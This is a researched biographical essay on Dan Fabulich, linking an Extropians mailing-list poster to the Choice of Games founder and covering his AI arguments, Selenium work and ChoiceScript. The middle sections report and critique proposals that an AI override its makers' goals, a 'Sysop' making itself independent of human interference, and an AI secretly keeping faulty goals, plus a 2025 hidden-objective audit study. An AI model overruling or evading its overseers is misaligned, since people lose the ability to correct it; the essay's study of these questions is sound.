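# Dan Fabulich: Extropians posts on AI, software work and Choice of Games

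## Are the mailing-list poster and the games founder the same person?

Dan Fabulich is a programmer and game writer who founded Choice of Games with Adam Strong-Morse in 2009. The company publishes interactive fiction, text-based stories in which the reader's input changes what happens. The *Dan Fabulich* entry on IFWiki, a wiki about interactive fiction, credits him as an author of two early titles, *Choice of the Dragon* and *Choice of Broadsides*, and with ChoiceScript, the scripting language the company's authors use. He also founded an interactive fiction meetup in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2010. The *Dan Fabulich* page on MobyGames, a database of game credits, lists him on 349 games, most of them for ChoiceScript.

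From at least September 1997, a Dan Fabulich also posted to Extropians, an email discussion list for transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind). The poster had a Yale University email address. He argued about ethics, politics and AI, several times with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then working out how to build an AI that would be good for people. He also argued at least once with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called himself a transhumanist in that exchange (Fabulich, 2000, *Re: Rebuilding the Extropy FAQ*).

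The mailing-list poster and the founder of Choice of Games may be the same person, but this needs checking. The latest known post from the Yale address dates from December 2000, about eight years before Choice of Games existed, and neither IFWiki nor MobyGames mentions a mailing list or a university.

### The lists and their archives

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, whose president was the philosopher Max More. In July 1996 the list moved to a new server and its posts began to appear in an archive. More (1996) then posted the movement's creed, *The Extropian Principles*, because many newer subscribers might never have read it. He defined extropy as a measure of "intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth", which Extropians wanted to increase. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described the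 Extropians less solemnly, as a California-centred crowd of "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" who meant to push ahead with every technology at once and get rid of governments along the way.

Besides Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the subscribers included the economist Robin Hanson and three people whose work on digital cash preceded Bitcoin: Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai. The index of the archive's August 2000 folder, headed *Extropians*, shows 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day.

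Yudkowsky founded SL4, a separate list on advanced AI and the singularity, the idea that smarter-than-human intelligence would bring change too fast or too strange to predict. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person could contemplate without alarm. SL4 also had a public archive.

The Extropians posts survive because the list put its mail on the open web early and people kept looking after the files. By May 2001 the archive had a new host with a search facility, and a subscriber, Fehlinger (2001), reported in *Diminishing degrees of separation* a startling discovery he had made with it that day. The pages now online have a footer dated 1 November 2002, when they were generated by hypermail, a program that turns email into web pages. Some pages are missing the sender's address after the opening bracket. Some dates are also unreliable. The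 index of the August 2000 folder gives a range from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' clocks were wrong. A single date stamp could therefore mislead, but a run of posts over three years is more reliable.

### What the list poster disclosed

The earliest known post from the Yale address, Fabulich's *Re: Solutions* (1997), dates from 15 September 1997. The address shows only that Yale had given him an account, and universities also give accounts to staff. A message of 29 August 2000, *Eliezer in Design for Dying* (Fabulich, 2000), is stronger evidence that he was a student. He wanted to look up a book by Timothy Leary that he was sure mentioned Yudkowsky, and complained that the Yale library had it but was closed, with classes still a few days off. In December he confirmed that he was a student when he wrote "I go to Yale".

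That remark comes from Fabulich's *Stalker Tricks* (2000), the most useful item in the archive. Yudkowsky had hinted that he knew a few tricks for finding things out about people. Fabulich replied with a short list of facts about himself and a bet that nobody would find anything else of interest. At Yale he fought with foam swords, had run a live-action game of *Vampire* and had acted in a couple of plays. He was a fan of the *Ultima* computer games and had written a walkthrough for the eighth. He liked puzzles and was interested in hypertext, though he did not think hypertext would work until there was anonymous electronic cash of the kind the cryptographer David Chaum had designed.

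This page is one of those without an address, but its signature links it to the Yale poster. The signature is two lines by e.e. cummings: "unless you love someone / nothing else makes any sense". The same lines end the reply to Bostrom, sent from the Yale address about four hours earlier that day. They also end Fabulich's *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000), a September answer to Yudkowsky about the goals of a self-improving AI. That message has also lost its address and is labelled "Non-member submission". The shared quotation, name and mailing list leave little doubt that one person wrote all these messages, even though plenty of people have quoted cummings in their email.

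A copy of the *Ultima VIII* walkthrough survives on a games website and confirms that a Dan Fabulich wrote such a guide, as the list poster had claimed. The guide, *Ultima 8*, breaks the game into 45 numbered tasks. Fabulich mentions in it that he is "experimenting with the WWW", which suggests the mid-1990s, but the document has no date. The website has masked the author's address, and the guide contains nothing about what he did afterwards.

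These posts connect Fabulich to Yale, but he doesn't give his year, degree or subject in any of them. The dates are consistent with a student who arrived in autumn 1997 and finished the usual four years in spring 2001. In a thread about choosing a major, his *Re: Majors was: Nanotech* (2000), the last known post from the Yale address, defends philosophy as worth studying, but that isn't enough evidence to report that he took a degree in it.

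### The founder's college friend

The other half of the evidence comes mainly from an essay Aaron Reed wrote about the 2018 game *Weyrwood* for the series 50 Years of Text Games. Reed, who writes about the history of interactive fiction, says the games founder put an old life-simulation game, *Alter Ego*, online in the early 2000s, noticed years later how many people were playing it, and started the company with "a college buddy, Adam Strong-Morse".

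Reed indicates that the founder made a friend at college who became his business partner, but he does not name the college. Evidence that it was Yale, from about 1997 to 2001, would all but settle that the poster and the founder are the same person, while a different college would put that in serious doubt. A biography of either Fabulich or Strong-Morse could identify the college, since Reed places both men there. IFWiki's entry does not mention education, and MobyGames has only a request for someone to write a biography.

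### The Cloudmakers

Reed adds that in 2001 the founder became "a major player in the Cloudmaker community". The Cloudmakers were players who jointly solved *The Beast*, an online mystery that a small team at Microsoft built to promote Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. SF Encyclopedia's *Beast, The* classes it as the first alternate reality game. Such a game tells its story through ordinary websites, telephone calls and faxes. Its makers never admit that it is a game, and piecing the story together takes many people's combined effort.

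*The Beast* came to public notice in April 2001, when film fans saw that the trailer credited Jeanine Salla as a "sentient machine therapist". Reed recounts in a separate essay on the game, 50 Years of Text Games' *2001*, that a web search for her name led to a network of sites from a fictional future where robots were common. Notches in the lettering of "SUMMER 2001" encoded a telephone number with a recorded message. The story involved the murder of Evan Chan and, behind it, a political dispute over whether AIs should have equal rights.

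The Cloudmakers formed on Yahoo Groups on 11 April, according to Unfiction's *Gaming the Game*, and grew to thousands of members. The designers had planned three months of puzzles, including some they expected nobody to solve without help. The group solved all of them on the first day, so the designers abandoned their plans and wrote new material as they went. Later in the game, a rogue AI that lived on nightmares began to disrupt the fictional websites. The players used their Yahoo group to compile a database of hundreds of members' bad dreams and announced it loudly as bait. The designers had no ending ready for the AI, so they let the trap work. The game ended in late July, when the players voted to grant AIs equal rights.

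All of this would have suited the list poster well, since he liked puzzles and hypertext and had spent part of the previous autumn arguing with Yudkowsky about what goals an AI should have. But it also suited thousands of other people, so the similar tastes are weak evidence that the two are the same person.

The last known post from the Yale address is dated 21 December 2000, less than four months before the Cloudmakers group was founded. If one man wrote in both places, his first messages to the Cloudmakers could well have carried the Yale address or the cummings lines, and a single such message would link the two records. But Yahoo removed the group's archived posts on 31 January 2020, according to 50 Years of Text Games, and the players' sites survive mostly as fragments in the Internet Archive.

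### How much a coincidence would have to explain

The main evidence is therefore the shared name, because Fabulich is a rare surname. If it were common, the name would be little reason to connect a Yale student in 2000 with a games publisher in 2009. For them to be different people, there would have to be two Dan Fabulichs who were both active in online communities around 2001 and both interested in games, puzzles and on-screen text. I found no sign of a second Dan Fabulich in either record.

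This argument has two weaknesses. Rare surnames cluster in families, and relatives often share first names and sometimes schools and hobbies, so a namesake is more likely than if names were distributed at random. The hobbies also overlap. Someone who plays *Ultima* in his teens is more likely than most to run a *Vampire* game at college and later join a puzzle-solving group, so these tastes count as roughly one piece of evidence. *Choice of the Vampire*, one of the company's early titles, does little to support the match, because IFWiki does not list it among the games the founder wrote.

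The list poster thought in 2000 that hypertext still needed a way to pay, or at least a private one. The games founder, as Reed quotes him, wanted to make it easy for one person "to write an interactive novel and make good money selling it online". Both were thinking about how writers of interactive text might get paid, which is a more specific parallel than a liking for fantasy games. But talk of electronic cash was not unusual on a list that Finney and Szabo read, and Choice of Games later sold its games through Steam and the ordinary app stores, without anonymous cash.

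Nothing in the two records conflicts, either. A student who left Yale in or soon after 2001 could have put *Alter Ego* online in the early 2000s and started a company with a college friend in 2009. Compatible dates don't prove that the poster and the founder are the same person, though a mismatch would have ruled it out.

The list poster and the games founder are probably the same person, but this is not established. A public statement from Fabulich, Strong-Morse or their company that the two met at Yale in the late 1990s would put the match beyond reasonable doubt. If the founder went to a different college, the match would be very unlikely. A later message on a programming list could also confirm it, if the message had the Yale address or the cummings signature and discussed software known to be the founder's. Without such evidence, quoting the list poster's opinions on AI as those of the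 Choice of Games co-founder would be unjustified.

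## What he argued on the Extropians and SL4 lists

The list poster's known messages, from September 1997 to December 2000, all went to the Extropians list. It is unclear whether he also wrote to SL4, but that list's archive could settle it. Over those three years he went from doubting Yudkowsky's plan for a superintelligent AI to defending it. The underlying disagreement was about whether there is one right set of goals for any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover.

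### Suffering and death

In the earliest message, Fabulich replied with a numbered list to a subscriber who wanted the political threads to turn to solving problems. His "Extropian Problem 1" was global pain, suffering and death, and he wrote that he had adopted extropian philosophy to solve it. He expected that in the long run technology would abolish death and rising productivity would bring wealth for all. In the meantime, he wanted governments to drop licence laws and price controls, and he told extropians to hire poor people and pay them in cash. He couldn't endorse all of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which he thought began to contradict itself after about Article 22, roughly where its economic and social rights start.

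The second problem Fabulich described was that most people he talked to found these ideas "ethically bankrupt". The reactions he listed included "What if our creations try to kill us?" and the complaint that only beings with souls should be intelligent. He considered presenting extropy as a kind of Christianity and thought it might work, but he disliked the pretence it would require.

Fabulich's messages from 1998 are less substantial. In April he answered a newcomer mostly by pasting passages from an FAQ on vitamins, calorie restriction and arrangements for freezing the dead. In September he commented on a draft of the movement's revised creed and suggested renaming the principle of "Dynamic Optimism" to "Critical Optimism". More (1998) settled on "Practical Optimism" in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, but explained there that this meant critical optimism.

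### Whose goals would a superintelligence serve?

Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI, an AI meant to repeatedly improve its own design. Nobody could tell it the meaning of life, so it would start with an interim goal of finding out. As Fabulich understood the argument, either some goals have value or none does. If none does, no choice is better than any other, so the AI can ignore that possibility, however likely it is. The AI should therefore act as though some goals have value, and work out which.

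Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that the argument leaves out a third possibility, that a goal may have value to one agent and none to another. He argued that this possibility can't be ignored, because it still requires particular actions of each agent and may require two rational and moral agents to fight each other. If the AI broke him down for spare parts, it would count that as good and he would count it as bad, and if value is relative to the agent, both would be correct. He concluded that in that case he would be right not to support building the AI.

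Yudkowsky answered the same morning that his design no longer depended on objective morality. The AI only had to assume that one option in each choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This fixes the logic but doesn't meet Fabulich's objection, since using him for parts might be what is most correct to the AI. Yudkowsky came closer to meeting it the next day, in a message to another subscriber. He supposed that a sufficiently superintelligent mind would arrive at the same truth whatever ideas it started with. If so, the AI and Fabulich would have no lasting conflict, because a wiser Fabulich would agree with the AI. Yudkowsky allowed that other people had to consider whether even very advanced minds might be "sensitive to the initial conditions".

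By the following March Fabulich had stopped asking whether anyone should build the seed. A subscriber called den Otter hoped to upload himself (copy his mind into a computer) before an AI arrived. Yudkowsky thought it more realistic to build a "Sysop" first, a superintelligence with built-in instructions that would settle people's conflicts. Fabulich proposed getting into space and working on the seed at the same time, both as fast as possible. He argued that the two jobs needed different specialists, and that someone could even write the AI from orbit by radio. Space would not protect people from a hostile superintelligence, he thought, but it would help against nanotechnology warfare and the other dangers on Earth. He wrote that den Otter might have good reasons to want no seed at all, but that this was "a totally unrealistic thing to hope for".

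Yudkowsky did not object to doing both, but worried that den Otter wanted to outlaw AI. Less than two hours after his first message, Fabulich asked what such a law would cover. Yudkowsky's plan began with a better programming language and a good debugger, so Fabulich asked whether the law would ban all debuggers or only smart ones, and whether it would ban compilers that optimise themselves. He added that once computers were big enough, somebody could search for an AI by brute force.

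These are good questions about a ban on the ingredients of AI, which look like ordinary software, but they don't show that delaying AI is impossible. Fabulich conceded that enough roadblocks might in principle let den Otter upload first. Instead of a ban, den Otter suggested that private individuals should explain the dangers to the leading AI scientists and their funders, and hinted at coercion if that failed.

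### The questions of 28 September 2000

In September Fabulich defended Yudkowsky's design against Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, who thought a Sysop could not deal wisely with people without having been one. She also thought that if it learned to model people well enough, it might acquire some of their problems. Fabulich, as Atkins quotes him, asked whether everybody who trains dogs starts thinking like a dog. Yudkowsky sided with Fabulich, writing that humans have to sympathise in order to understand because they can't work out abstractly what their emotional machinery will do, whereas a seed AI with the source code for emotions could simulate them. Atkins then wondered where the AI would get that source code without uploading a few people.

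Atkins had also asked where the AI's first goals would come from. Fabulich replied that she clearly hadn't read the designs. Eighteen months earlier he had told Yudkowsky that he had "a big problem" with the same starting goals.

Two weeks after this argument, Yudkowsky (2000) posed harder questions to the list in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*. He used "Friendliness" to mean that an AI's goals are good for people. Friendliness was to be the AI's supergoal, the goal at the top of its goal system. Everything else, from playing chess to rewriting its own code, would be a subgoal, which the AI would pursue only because it served a higher goal. Yudkowsky withheld his own solutions and ruled out "ad-hoc patches". An answer had to be a basic feature of the AI's architecture or of the method for programming it. Fabulich replied a little over two hours later.

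The first question is whether a later, far more intelligent version of an AI would give priority to its rich subgoals over its thin supergoal, Friendliness. The best chess move is much the same whether an AI is ultimately friendly or hostile, so the AI will learn a great deal about chess, and about improving itself, but very little about Friendliness, which stays as simple and "brittle" as the programmers left it.

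Fabulich said that it would, and called this "a feature, not a bug". He argued that the programmers should want the AI to work out its own goals. If it concluded that the meaning of life was X, it had to be able to replace the top-level goal they had given it with X. He described Friendliness as something "we hope that it keeps in mind" while it pursued its true goal, the truth.

Fabulich's answer doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry about drift, in which an AI comes to value self-improvement for its own sake because it has practiced it so much, without having discovered anything about the meaning of life. Fabulich described an AI that revises its supergoal for a reason, but he offered no way to tell such a revision from drift, or to allow it without also allowing drift.

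### Does better reasoning lead to good goals?

Fabulich's answer can still be read as a proposal of its own. It is safe only if there is a truth about what is good, the AI finds it, and finding it changes what the AI does.

The strongest argument for this view is that programmers make mistakes. People have been very confident in moral views that their descendants rejected, partly because someone persuaded them by reasoning. An AI with a fixed supergoal would carry out its makers' errors with superhuman skill. If moral questions have answers, a more intelligent mind should be better at finding them, as it would be in physics.

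Yudkowsky's direct reply to Fabulich is not known, but his other messages show that he still accepted part of this. Earlier that month a subscriber had asked him how to keep an AI focused on Friendliness once it began to ask existential questions. Yudkowsky replied that if there was no objective morality, the questions had no answers and would do no harm, and that if there was, the programmers' initial suggestions would "get junked anyway". As a safeguard for the first case, he had recently added default goals for the AI to follow if it found no meaning of life, which Fabulich's version lacks. A subscriber who signed as xgl summed up the revised design by saying that the AI would act because something was objectively right, or because it had nothing better to do.

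The trouble lies mainly in the last step, from knowing what is good to doing it. An AI could understand what is good for people and still pursue something else. Yudkowsky himself later made this one of his central claims, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent can pursue more or less any compact goal. In stating it, he also rejects moral internalism, the view that anyone who recognises a moral truth is thereby moved to act on it. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying point by point, agreed that AIs were not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to be sure about.

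Yudkowsky next argued in that exchange that an AI whose goal was making paperclips could hurt you without hating you, because you are made of atoms it can use. This is very close to Fabulich's 1999 point about spare parts. An AI whose real goal was finding the truth would also have uses for those atoms, in computers and experiments.

A defender of Fabulich could propose that the programmers tell the AI to do whatever turns out to be right, so that a moral discovery would change its behaviour. But then the AI would be good because of an instruction that came from people. Atkins had made a version of this point to Yudkowsky. If an AI puts the value of some goal at 37, she asked, why not 3, or infinity, unless it already has some value to judge by? Yudkowsky had said he was confident partly because his own goals had the same structure as the ones he meant to build. Atkins answered that he also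 had a lot of internal machinery that the AI would lack.

I think the case against Fabulich's answer is clearly stronger. Better reasoning helps an AI correct false beliefs and find better ways to get what it wants. That would improve the conduct of an AI that already wanted something decent, but it doesn't make an AI want something decent.

Yudkowsky also changed his mind. In November 2000 he admitted he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI because he had assumed that morality was objective. The following June, his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out a detailed architecture for benevolent goals. By December 2004 he was telling the SL4 list that his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences had been a mistake. He had ended up near the position Fabulich had held when criticising him in 1999, while Fabulich had adopted something like the view Yudkowsky was leaving.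 None of Fabulich's known posts explains what changed his mind.

### Correcting an AI, and catching it out

The second question of 28 September was how to get an early, primitive seed AI to let you correct a mistake in its goals, when the correction would interfere with what it is currently trying to achieve.

Fabulich found it hard to see the problem. If the AI was that primitive, he argued, the programmers could shut it down and restart it with a new design. Or from the start they could have given it the goal of trying to do what they asked "even if we change our minds". Once shutting it down was no longer feasible, they would have to explain to it why it should adopt the new goals, and he hoped it would "see the light".

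The built-in goal is the best idea in his reply, and the only one that meets Yudkowsky's demand for a basic feature of the design. An AI that wants to do what its programmers currently ask has no reason to resist when they change their minds, because a correction is just another request. But this goal is hard to reconcile with his first answer, in which he wanted an AI that could overrule its makers whenever it reasoned its way to something better. Obedience might be among the first things it overruled. He could reply that he proposed obedience only for the early stages. After that, correcting the AI depends entirely on persuasion, which works only if the AI's reasoning leads it to good goals, the assumption that failed above.

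Yudkowsky didn't expect to keep control either. Two weeks earlier he had written that a Sysop would make itself independent of human interference as a logical consequence of wanting to be friendly. It would remove the interference without harming the humans, since harming them would mean the subgoal of independence was overriding the supergoal of friendliness. That makes it more important to get the supergoal right before the Sysop takes over.

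As a bonus problem, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could think of a method that might help identify when the AI wants to keep its faulty goals and realises that it has to do so secretly.

Fabulich argued that while an AI was still primitive, people might be smart enough to detect its deception by examining its inner workings, but that this would become unfeasible "very early on". After that, he wrote, they could only watch it closely and ask it questions, as they would with a human whose motives they doubted.

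Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a problem close to this one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective, which was to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train such models. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three teams, which had access to the model's internals and training data, found it, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Inspection was therefore still useful on a system well beyond what anyone in 2000 would have called primitive, and questioning alone, the method Fabulich expected to fall back on, did worst. He hadn't considered searching the training data. But the researchers had planted the objective themselves, and Fabulich's pessimism was about an AI more intelligent than the people examining it, which this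 model was not.

### Extropy and fascism

In December 2000 subscribers were rewriting the list's FAQ. Fabulich wanted the new version to say whether all extropians were libertarians, whether Extropianism was a cult, and whether a copy of a person would be that person. He still distrusted government. That September he had predicted that if technology for watching anyone anywhere were ever built, governments would ban the public from using it, citing privacy, and keep it for themselves.

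The rewriting led to an argument about what extropy was. Fabulich insisted that it was a normative term, one that expresses a value, while entropy was only a physical variable. No extropian, he argued, opposed the increase of physical entropy. They endorsed spontaneous order, which is produced by processes that increase entropy, and opposed things running down and becoming all alike. His view had become more careful since 1997, when he quoted without complaint a definition of extropy as the forces that "oppose entropy".

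Fabulich argued that if extropy is a value, a person can want radical technology without holding that value. His example was a Nazi future in which an Aryan elite lived forever and enslaved or crushed everyone else. Its rulers might be transhumanists, but nothing about their society would be extropic.

Nick Bostrom objected that a fascist could not be a transhumanist. He argued that suppressing a group of people violates the Transhumanist Declaration, which advocates the well-being of all sentience, and that transhumanists put great weight on individual choice. Fabulich replied that he was not a fascist and thought the arguments he was about to give were wrong. He wanted only to show that somebody could hold them consistently.

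His first imagined fascist has a narrow idea of who counts as human. Fabulich pointed out that plenty of secular humanists put people above horses and cattle, and this fascist views other races as they view those animals. A second fascist accepts that everyone is human but believes persecuting a minority makes life better for everyone else, as punishing criminals does. Fabulich called both views false but argued that a false belief can be consistent with transhumanism. Bostrom himself had granted that there could be a flat-earth transhumanist, who would be "just very stupid".

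Fabulich was right that being wrong differs from being inconsistent, but he didn't fully answer Bostrom. The first fascist can't accept the clause about all sentience, so Fabulich had to say that the clause, which he personally agreed with, was not essential to transhumanism. The dispute is therefore largely about a definition. Fabulich also answered the point about choice as though it were about welfare. The passage Bostrom quoted says that individuals are usually the best judges of their own good and have a moral right to use technology to extend their capacities. A fascist who denies that right to a minority contradicts the passage even if he is correct about everyone else's welfare.

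Fabulich didn't make the connection, but the two fascists also bear on what he had written about AI in September. The second is mistaken about how persecution affects human welfare, and an intelligent mind seeking the truth might well correct him. The first could get every fact right and still not care about the people he excludes.

Four days later he wrote about the singularity more cheerfully. A subscriber had suggested that neuroscience might be a way to reach it, and Fabulich said he had long thought that people might merge their minds, which he called "Borganization" after the collective species in *Star Trek*. But he argued that because brains are slow, hard to copy and take years to grow, the merged mind should first work out how to move itself into something faster and more stable, "Like, say, electrons."

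## Software work, ChoiceScript and Choice of Games

Fabulich came to interactive fiction through *Alter Ego*, a game that the psychologist Peter Favaro wrote in 1986. It takes the player through the whole life of an "ordinary" American in multiple-choice episodes. The male and female versions were sold separately at $35 each. Fabulich ported the game to Java in the early 2000s and ran it on his own server. According to Reed, he planned to add single parents, gay characters and more interesting jobs, but the changes were too big a task and the game stayed more or less as it was.

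Fabulich later argued for leaving it that way, in a signed note on the website of the current edition, which Choose Multiple produces. He wrote that it would be easy to let players date people of their own sex, but that gay Americans in 1986 faced prejudiced employers and sometimes hostile families, so an honest version would need new episodes, with different ones for gay men, lesbians and bisexual people. Race raises the same difficulty. Nobody in the game discriminates against the player, so many readers have assumed that the character is white. The player also lives for eighty years or more without any politics, war or new technology. Fixing all this would take dozens of rewrites or more, so Fabulich kept Favaro's text as a historical artifact and invited people to write new life stories.

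### Browser testing at BEA and Redfin

In the mid-2000s a Dan Fabulich worked at the software company BEA and contributed to Selenium, a free tool that controls a web browser automatically so that programmers can test websites. Jason Huggins had started it in 2004 at the consultancy Thoughtworks. For security, browsers stop a script from one website from controlling pages from another, but a testing script needs to do this. Huggins's colleagues got around the restriction with a server that let programs written in any language control the browser.

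Fabulich and a colleague at BEA, Nelson Sproul, thought this design was too inflexible. According to the project's own *Selenium History*, they copied the code and turned it into a standalone server with a built-in web proxy. A proxy fetches pages for the browser, so the test script and the website can appear to come from the same place. Thoughtworks' *Happy 10th Birthday Selenium* dates their "very large patch" to 2005–6. The patch became Selenium Remote Control, which replaced the older server. In 2007 Fabulich moved to the property company Redfin, which paid for part of his time on Selenium and encouraged him to give talks.

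The Selenium developer and the founder of Choice of Games are very probably the same man. The evidence is mostly the rare name, since neither history mentions games, but the work also fits. Thoughtworks had written the first Selenium server in Java, the language of the *Alter Ego* port, and the games founder's GitHub account includes sitemapgen4j, a Java library that generates sitemaps, the files that list a website's pages for search engines.

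Other projects on the account seem to have come from running a company with hundreds of apps. One is a library for App Store Connect, Apple's service for managing apps on its store. Another turns reviews on Google's app store into a subscription feed.

### Starting the company

Around 2008 Fabulich looked at the logs of the server that ran *Alter Ego* and found that the game was getting millions of page views a month. Reed takes this to mean tens of thousands of players. The game had almost no graphics and was more than twenty years old, so Fabulich wondered whether the gamebooks of the 1980s were due for a revival. People could now also read them on smartphones and e-readers. In 2009 he and Strong-Morse started Choice of Games to find out whether anyone would pay for gamebooks.

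Their first game was *Choice of the Dragon*, in which the player is a dragon who kidnaps princesses and sleeps on treasure. It was released on 2 January 2010, when Strong-Morse (2010) wrote in *Announcing "Choice of the Dragon"* that the game "is now live". IFWiki gives the same date. The iPhone version followed on 6 January. Reed dates the game to 2009, along with the company and ChoiceScript. His date for the game probably reflects when it was written, since the copyright notice in Choice of Games' *Credits* starts in 2009.

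Both founders hold the copyright, but it is only partly clear how they divided the work. IFWiki's *ChoiceScript* names Fabulich alone as the creator of the language. Strong-Morse wrote the early announcements and explained the first game's approach to gender in a post on Choice of Games' *Choice of the Dragon* page. Many video games assume that the hero is male, and Strong-Morse was firmly committed from the start to avoiding that. The founders later required every game they published to let players choose their character's gender and sexuality, which was still unusual in 2010.

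The third important early member was Jason Hill, a friend of Fabulich's. In *Coming Soon*, Hill (2010) introduced himself to readers that June and said that "my old friend Dan" had recruited him in the spring, while he was between jobs. Hill wrote *Choice of the Vampire* because he liked the genre, although he admitted that the audience had not really been asking for a vampire game.

### Is ChoiceScript open source?

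On 25 January 2010 the company put the ChoiceScript interpreter, the program that runs the games, on Fabulich's GitHub account. *ChoiceScript Interpreter Available at GitHub* (Strong-Morse, 2010) announced it along with a sample game and some automated tests. Anyone can still read, download and change the code, but it isn't open source in the usual sense, which requires allowing use for any purpose, including business.

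Choice of Games' *ChoiceScript License (CSL) v1.0* allows only non-commercial use of the interpreter and the scripts that authors write for it. It prohibits selling a game or earning money from advertisements beside it. Anyone who modifies the interpreter must give Fabulich and Strong-Morse (under the name Adam Morse) free and unrestricted rights to the changes. The founders can therefore sell improvements made by volunteers, who need a commercial licence to make money with the improved program themselves.

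That licence costs 25% of the author's gross proceeds, according to a company FAQ that a user quotes in the forum thread *I'm just new here and I've began writing my first game*. Even a "Donate" button on the game's web page counts as making money. The arrangement makes ChoiceScript free for hobbyists and gives authors who want to sell their work a reason to publish through the company.

### How a choice changes the story

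If every choice splits the story permanently, the writer soon has too much to write. Ten decisions with two options each would produce 1,024 endings. Old gamebooks often dealt with this by killing the reader's character after a wrong choice. ChoiceScript games mostly use what Choice of Games calls delayed branching, in which a choice changes a number and the number affects the plot later.

In *Choice of the Dragon*, for example, a knight attacks and the player picks a way to fight. Each option has its own few lines of text in the script. If the player knocks the knight off his horse with a sweep of the tail, the dragon devours the horse. One command then adds 10% to the dragon's cunning, and another jumps to a passage labelled "Victory". Other ways of fighting can lead to the same passage with different changes to the numbers. A later scene can then check whether the dragon's cunning is high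 enough for a plan to work. Reed quotes a description of the player's decisions as "sort of taking a vote about what will happen next".

Delayed branching saves a great deal of writing, but it makes consequences harder to notice. A player may think a choice did nothing when it added a few points that matter three chapters later. In March 2010, Fabulich posted five rules for authors on the company's blog, the first of which was that every option should have real consequences. He thought the rule was uncontroversial but hard to follow consistently, and advised authors to consider deleting false choices. Delayed branching satisfies the rule only if later scenes use those points.

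When a game scores players on a single scale from good to evil, most decide early which they are and then keep confirming it, so the company asks authors to use several qualities that can conflict. In Isabella Shaw's *Weyrwood*, a fantasy about manners and magic, a forest creature offers the player some of the magic thorns that protect people's souls in exchange for the player's ability to lie. The player can agree or try to trade principles, empathy, subtlety or boldness instead. All of these could be useful later, so no choice is obviously correct.

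Games built this way are difficult to check by hand, because the same scene can read differently depending on what the player did hours before. One of ChoiceScript's automated tests looks for places where the story loops forever or stops unexpectedly. Another plays the game at random thousands of times and reports which passages hardly ever appear. Some of these passages may be rare only because they depend on consistent behavior, such as being cruel at every opportunity, which leads to numbers that random play seldom produces. The author can decide whether a real player is likely to reach them.

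### Fairmath

The 10% added to the dragon's cunning is not ten points, and it isn't 10% of the current score either. ChoiceScript has a rule called fairmath for scores that run from 0 to 100. An increase closes a percentage of the gap between the score and 100, and a decrease takes away a percentage of the score itself. For a score x and a change of p per cent, the formulas are:

- increase: x + (100 − x) × p/100
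- decrease: x − x × p/100

A 10% increase therefore raises a score of 50 by a tenth of the remaining 50 points, to 55. At 90, only 10 points remain, so the same increase raises the score to 91. Decreases take a percentage of the current score, so high scores lose the most. In the examples in ChoiceScript Wiki's *Arithmetic operators*, a 20% decrease lowers a score of 90 to 72, 50 to 40, and 10 to 8.

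The formulas often produce fractions. In the forum thread *Fairmath rounding*, a user who wanted to add 5% to 47 calculated 49.65 and asked what the program would do with it. Another user ran the command and got 49, so increases round down. Decreases appear to round up. The *Chapbook* example for Twine, a rival tool for making text games, copies the rule but rounds to the nearest whole number, which would give 50.

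Rounding has a larger effect near the ends of the scale. A 10% increase takes 90 to 91, but the next one gives 91.9, which rounds down to 91. A player can keep choosing the cunning option for the rest of the game without raising the score any further, unless the author has written some larger increases. The user who asked about rounding was trying to get the best possible scores, and went "back to the drawing board". According to the wiki, no change can take a score above 99 or below 1. A 100% increase would give exactly 100 even with rounding, so the program must also have a fixed limit.

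The rule also pulls scores towards the middle. The table shows what happens when a player gains 10% and then loses 10%, with increases rounded down and decreases rounded up.

| Starting score | After a 10% increase | After a 10% decrease from there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 18 |
| 50 | 55 | 50 |
| 90 | 91 | 82 |

A character with an extreme personality therefore has to keep acting in character to stay extreme. Authors can use the same command at any score without pushing it off the scale. But the effect of a choice is hard to work out in advance, so members of the company's forum built an online calculator to help.

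### From one free game to hundreds

*Choice of the Dragon* was free and eventually had more than a million downloads. *Choice of Broadsides*, a naval adventure, followed on 1 April 2010. By then the company's website already hosted a game by an outside author, a murder mystery set at a cinema. On 17 April Fabulich invited others to send in finished games and offered them 75% of the revenue.

Amazon's Kindle suited text games, and the company advertised to readers more than to gamers. In Choice of Games' *Interactive Fiction Roars Back to Life on Kindle* (2010), Fabulich said text-based interactive fiction had been "mostly dormant for almost twenty years". That was fair for the commercial market, but hobbyists had kept writing text games throughout. He knew some of them, having founded his Bay Area meetup the same year. IFWiki also lists him on the advisory board of the Interactive Fiction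 Technology Foundation.

Reed reports that the company soon made a steady profit and was releasing a dozen or more titles a year. In 2014 it published the first text-only game on Steam, the largest store for computer games. The next year it persuaded the Science Fiction & Fantasy Writers of America to accept it as a qualifying publisher, which let its authors use their games to join. The association, which gives the Nebula Awards, added a prize for game writing in 2019, and several of the company's games have since been nominated.

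By 2018 the company had released more than a hundred interactive novels under its main label, not counting those from Hosted Games, the label for authors who want less editing and fewer restrictions. A third label, Heart's Choice, publishes romances. MobyGames credits Fabulich on 349 games, including 167 from Hosted Games, 158 from Choice of Games and 17 from Heart's Choice. Most of these credits are for the ChoiceScript language, so the total reflects how widely authors have used it rather than how many games he worked on himself. The list is out of date, since its newest games are from 2024.

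The main label works much like a book publisher. An author proposes a story and agrees on an outline with an editor, who then reviews the chapters as they come in. The company pays for the cover, runs the tests and handles the app stores, while the author keeps the rights to the story. Players pay once for the whole story instead of buying choices as they go. *Weyrwood* took more than a year, as most of the titles do. Shaw, an opera singer who had never made a game before, was on stage in Helsinki a week before it came out.

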